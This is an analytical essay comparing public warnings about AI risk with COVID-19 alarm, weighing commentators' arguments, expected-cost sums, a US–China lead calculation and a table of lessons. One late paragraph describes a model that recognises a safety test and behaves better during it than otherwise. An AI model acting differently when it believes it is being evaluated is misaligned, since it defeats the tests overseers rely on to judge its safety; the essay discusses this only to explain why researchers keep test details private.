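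The long school closures and the early dismissal of a laboratory leak support Bate's point about overconfidence. The record on emergency powers is more mixed, since governments eventually lifted lockdowns and many American states have limited health officials' powers. Bate's alternative, relying on liability, competition and reputation to restrain private companies, is also weaker than it looks. A company worth $1 trillion that caused $100 trillion of harm could pay for at most 1% of it, and nobody could sue after human extinction. His essay also describes the argument that competition ensures someone will cut corners. The paradox is therefore a better argument for giving any government powers over AI an expiry date than for having no such powers.

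The comparison returned in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, had resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI might wipe out humanity by the end of the decade. *The AI Tipping Point* (Perrigo, 2026) reported that his resignation drew public attention to AI safety. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then wrote that "we must slow the pace" of improving AI's capabilities. *AIpocalypse Now* (Ferguson, 2026) quotes this as an example of the irrational decisions people make once everyone is talking about a danger.

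Gary Bauer, a conservative campaigner, asks in The Patriot Post's *AI Panic and COVID* (2026) whether the alarm over AI is "this election year's COVID". He accuses Democrats of using the virus to shut down the economy and rig the 2020 election, and suspects them of using AI the same way before the midterms. He offers no evidence that the election was rigged, and Republican governors closed schools and businesses in spring 2020 too. Election timing also can't explain the warnings about AI, because the Center for AI Safety published its statement about 18 months before the next national election.

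Bauer's better argument is about China, which he puts six to nine months behind the United States. If American companies slow down while Chinese companies do not, the lead shrinks by

months of slowdown × (1 − new speed / old speed)

If the United States halved its pace of AI development and China did not, a six-month lead would last a year. The United States could therefore slow down briefly on its own without losing its lead, but an open-ended slowdown would need China's agreement. The lead may last longer than this calculation suggests, because a follower who learns from the leader's work would probably slow down too.

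In *The AI Doom Is Y2K, Climate Change, and COVID*, Strom (2026) suggests that someone planned the alarm, but concedes that there is "no direct proof". Y2K, the fear that computers would fail when the year 2000 began, is an awkward example of a false alarm because programmers spent years correcting the fault. It may instead be an example of the prevention paradox.

In *‘AI extinction’ is the new Covid panic*, Lind (2026) warns against rushed regulation and argues that existing laws, with some changes, can deal with threats from AI. He sees AI as a tool with separate uses in fields such as medicine, commerce and national security, not as one technology that needs a single regulator. This approach works well for a faulty medical device, and California's lawsuit against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in shows that states are willing to sue AI companies without a new federal law. But courts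 usually act after the harm, and governments can fail to plan for a danger that fits no existing category, as British officials did when they prepared for flu and not for a coronavirus.

### Pandemics and AI, point by point

Both comparisons leave out differences that affect what people can learn from COVID-19. The table gives one lesson for each point.

| Point of comparison | Lesson from pandemics | How it applies to AI |
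|---|---|---|
| Past instances | Use past outbreaks to estimate the yearly risk | Fails to transfer |
| Feedback on advice | Give the best current advice and revise it | Weaker for catastrophes |
| Who warns | Declare interests and let outsiders check | Stronger |
| Disagreement over probability | Give a range with the estimate | Weaker |
| What an individual can do | Give people something useful to do | Weaker, except for jobs |
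| Who bears the cost | Assess the harm a precaution will do | Stronger |
| Whether the danger reacts | Publish what is known | Weaker for details of safety tests |

British officials could estimate the yearly chance of a flu pandemic by counting past ones. AI has no past catastrophes to count, and their absence so far is little help in estimating the risk. ChatGPT made this kind of AI widely known about four years ago, and even if the risk had been 50% a year, the chance of getting through four years safely would have been 6% (0.5⁴). The systems also change so quickly that a safe year with one generation is weak evidence about the next.

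Sceptics sometimes point to past predictions of doom instead. CSIS's *AI and Rumors of Impending Doom*, a commentary from a Washington think tank, calls AI the latest in a series of panics that all proved wrong. One example is a pundit's 2019 forecast that the next pandemic would quickly kill tens of millions, which the commentary contrasts with 7 million deaths from COVID-19. But the 7 million includes only reported deaths, and WHO's estimate of excess deaths is about three times as high, which makes the forecast look roughly right. Such lists also can't include a correct prediction of human extinction, because nobody would be left to write them.

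Feedback came quickly during the pandemic. Deaths followed infections by about three weeks, and Denmark's reopened schools soon gave other countries evidence. AI developers also get quick feedback on small failures, but nobody can test advice on preventing a permanent loss of control by trying it and counting the results. Developers have to generalise from weaker systems, a step Krakovna thinks governments got wrong after SARS. Warning people that advice will change is less useful if the decisive evidence would arrive only with the disaster.

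Many of the best-known warnings about AI come from companies that sell it, unlike health agencies' warnings about COVID-19. This makes people on both the left and the right suspicious. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that talk of apocalypse draws attention away from data centres and military uses while executives get rich. The virologist Angela Rasmussen called Anthropic's recent warnings about AI and bioweapons "an attempt at evading regulation", according to Honigsbaum.

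Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, replies that company leaders were giving the same warnings before they had AI companies, and that independent experts are just as worried. He cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which more than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. The survey is good evidence that companies did not invent the fear, although the most worried researchers may have been more likely to answer. Some rules that companies propose may still be self-interested, because an executive can sincerely fear AI and also prefer regulation that hurts smaller rivals.

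A financial stake also doesn't show which position someone will take. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen both stood to gain from AI, but Altman asked Congress to regulate it in May 2023 (Shin, 2023, *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen says he wrote ‘Why AI will save the*), and a month later Andreessen dismissed such demands as hysterical. Readers need to know about such interests, as they needed to know about Peter Daszak's when he drafted the *Lancet* letter, but they also need evidence they can check without trusting Altman or Andreessen.

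Experts also disagree far more about the probability of an AI catastrophe than they did about the fatality rate of COVID-19, which patient data narrowed down within months. Honigsbaum gives a range of 1% to 50% for extinction by AI, depending on whom one asks. This range mostly reflects different assumptions rather than uncertainty in a measurement, so experiments on how people react to ranges for unemployment or vaccines may not show how they would react to this one.

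The disagreement about probability matters for some precautions and not for others. Suppose, with invented figures, that an AI catastrophe would cost $100 trillion and a precaution would reduce the expected loss by a tenth. The precaution is worth up to $100 billion if the probability of catastrophe is 1%, and up to $5 trillion if it is 50%. A $1 billion inspection programme is worth its cost at either probability, so people who disagree about the probability could still agree on the programme. A slowdown that costs $1 trillion is worthwhile only if the probability is above 10%. These sums greatly understate the loss if the catastrophe is extinction, which has no sensible price.

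During the pandemic, almost anyone could wash their hands or avoid a crowded room. Shumer could likewise tell readers to practise with AI, save money and avoid new debts, because he was mainly warning about jobs. But SFist notes that he also described AI that might create biological weapons or help build permanent surveillance states, and none of his personal advice helps much with those. When a speaker combines the two kinds of danger, people who have prepared for one may feel prepared for both.

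School closures seriously harmed children, who were at little risk from the virus. Slowing AI would first hurt companies and investors, but it would also hurt people who would have benefited from the technology. Chilson and Frazier (2026), in *Something big is happening in AI, but that’s the only thing*, describe a father who used Google's Gemini to research his son's fatal illness and get him the care he needed. Parents could see their children missing school, but a patient whose treatment arrives two years late may never know that a slowdown delayed it, so officials would have even more reason to estimate the harm beforehand. A country that slows AI on its own also gets less protection than one that locks down on its own, because an AI catastrophe could start elsewhere.

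A virus evolves, but it can't learn from what people say about it, as an AI model can. Developers train models on huge amounts of text, which can include warnings about AI and descriptions of safety tests. A model that recognises a test might behave better during it than it otherwise would. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep some details of their tests private, even though this makes their conclusions harder to check. Warnings can also affect people differently in the two cases. The COVID-19 warnings of February 2020 gave nobody a reason to want more of the virus, but telling investors and generals that AI will soon be immensely powerful may encourage them to build it faster.

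### What the comparison might do to an audience

None of these writers cites an experiment on how people react when someone compares AI to COVID-19. Chilson and Frazier say that opening an essay with a pandemic that killed millions will inevitably evoke fear, and that frightened people miss opportunities. That is plausible, but fear could also prompt useful preparation.

In the United States, the comparison may divide readers by party. "February 2020" could remind one person of ignored warnings and another of the closures that followed. Strom reproduces a post predicting that after COVID-19 it would be hard to persuade people to let a worldwide elite control AI. Americans do not yet divide sharply by party over whether AI is moving too fast, so a speaker who brings up the pandemic could introduce a partisan disagreement they would otherwise avoid.

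Researchers could test this by giving people the same warning about AI with a pandemic comparison, another comparison or none. They would need to measure alarm, trust in the speaker and understanding of the danger, and compare the effects on Republicans and Democrats. They could also try the version in om.co's *Living in the Petri Dish of the Future* (2026), in which AI resembles COVID-19 because the public is again watching scientists argue and reverse themselves before the results are in. This version doesn't imply how frightened people should be, and it might work as a warning that today's claims about AI will change.
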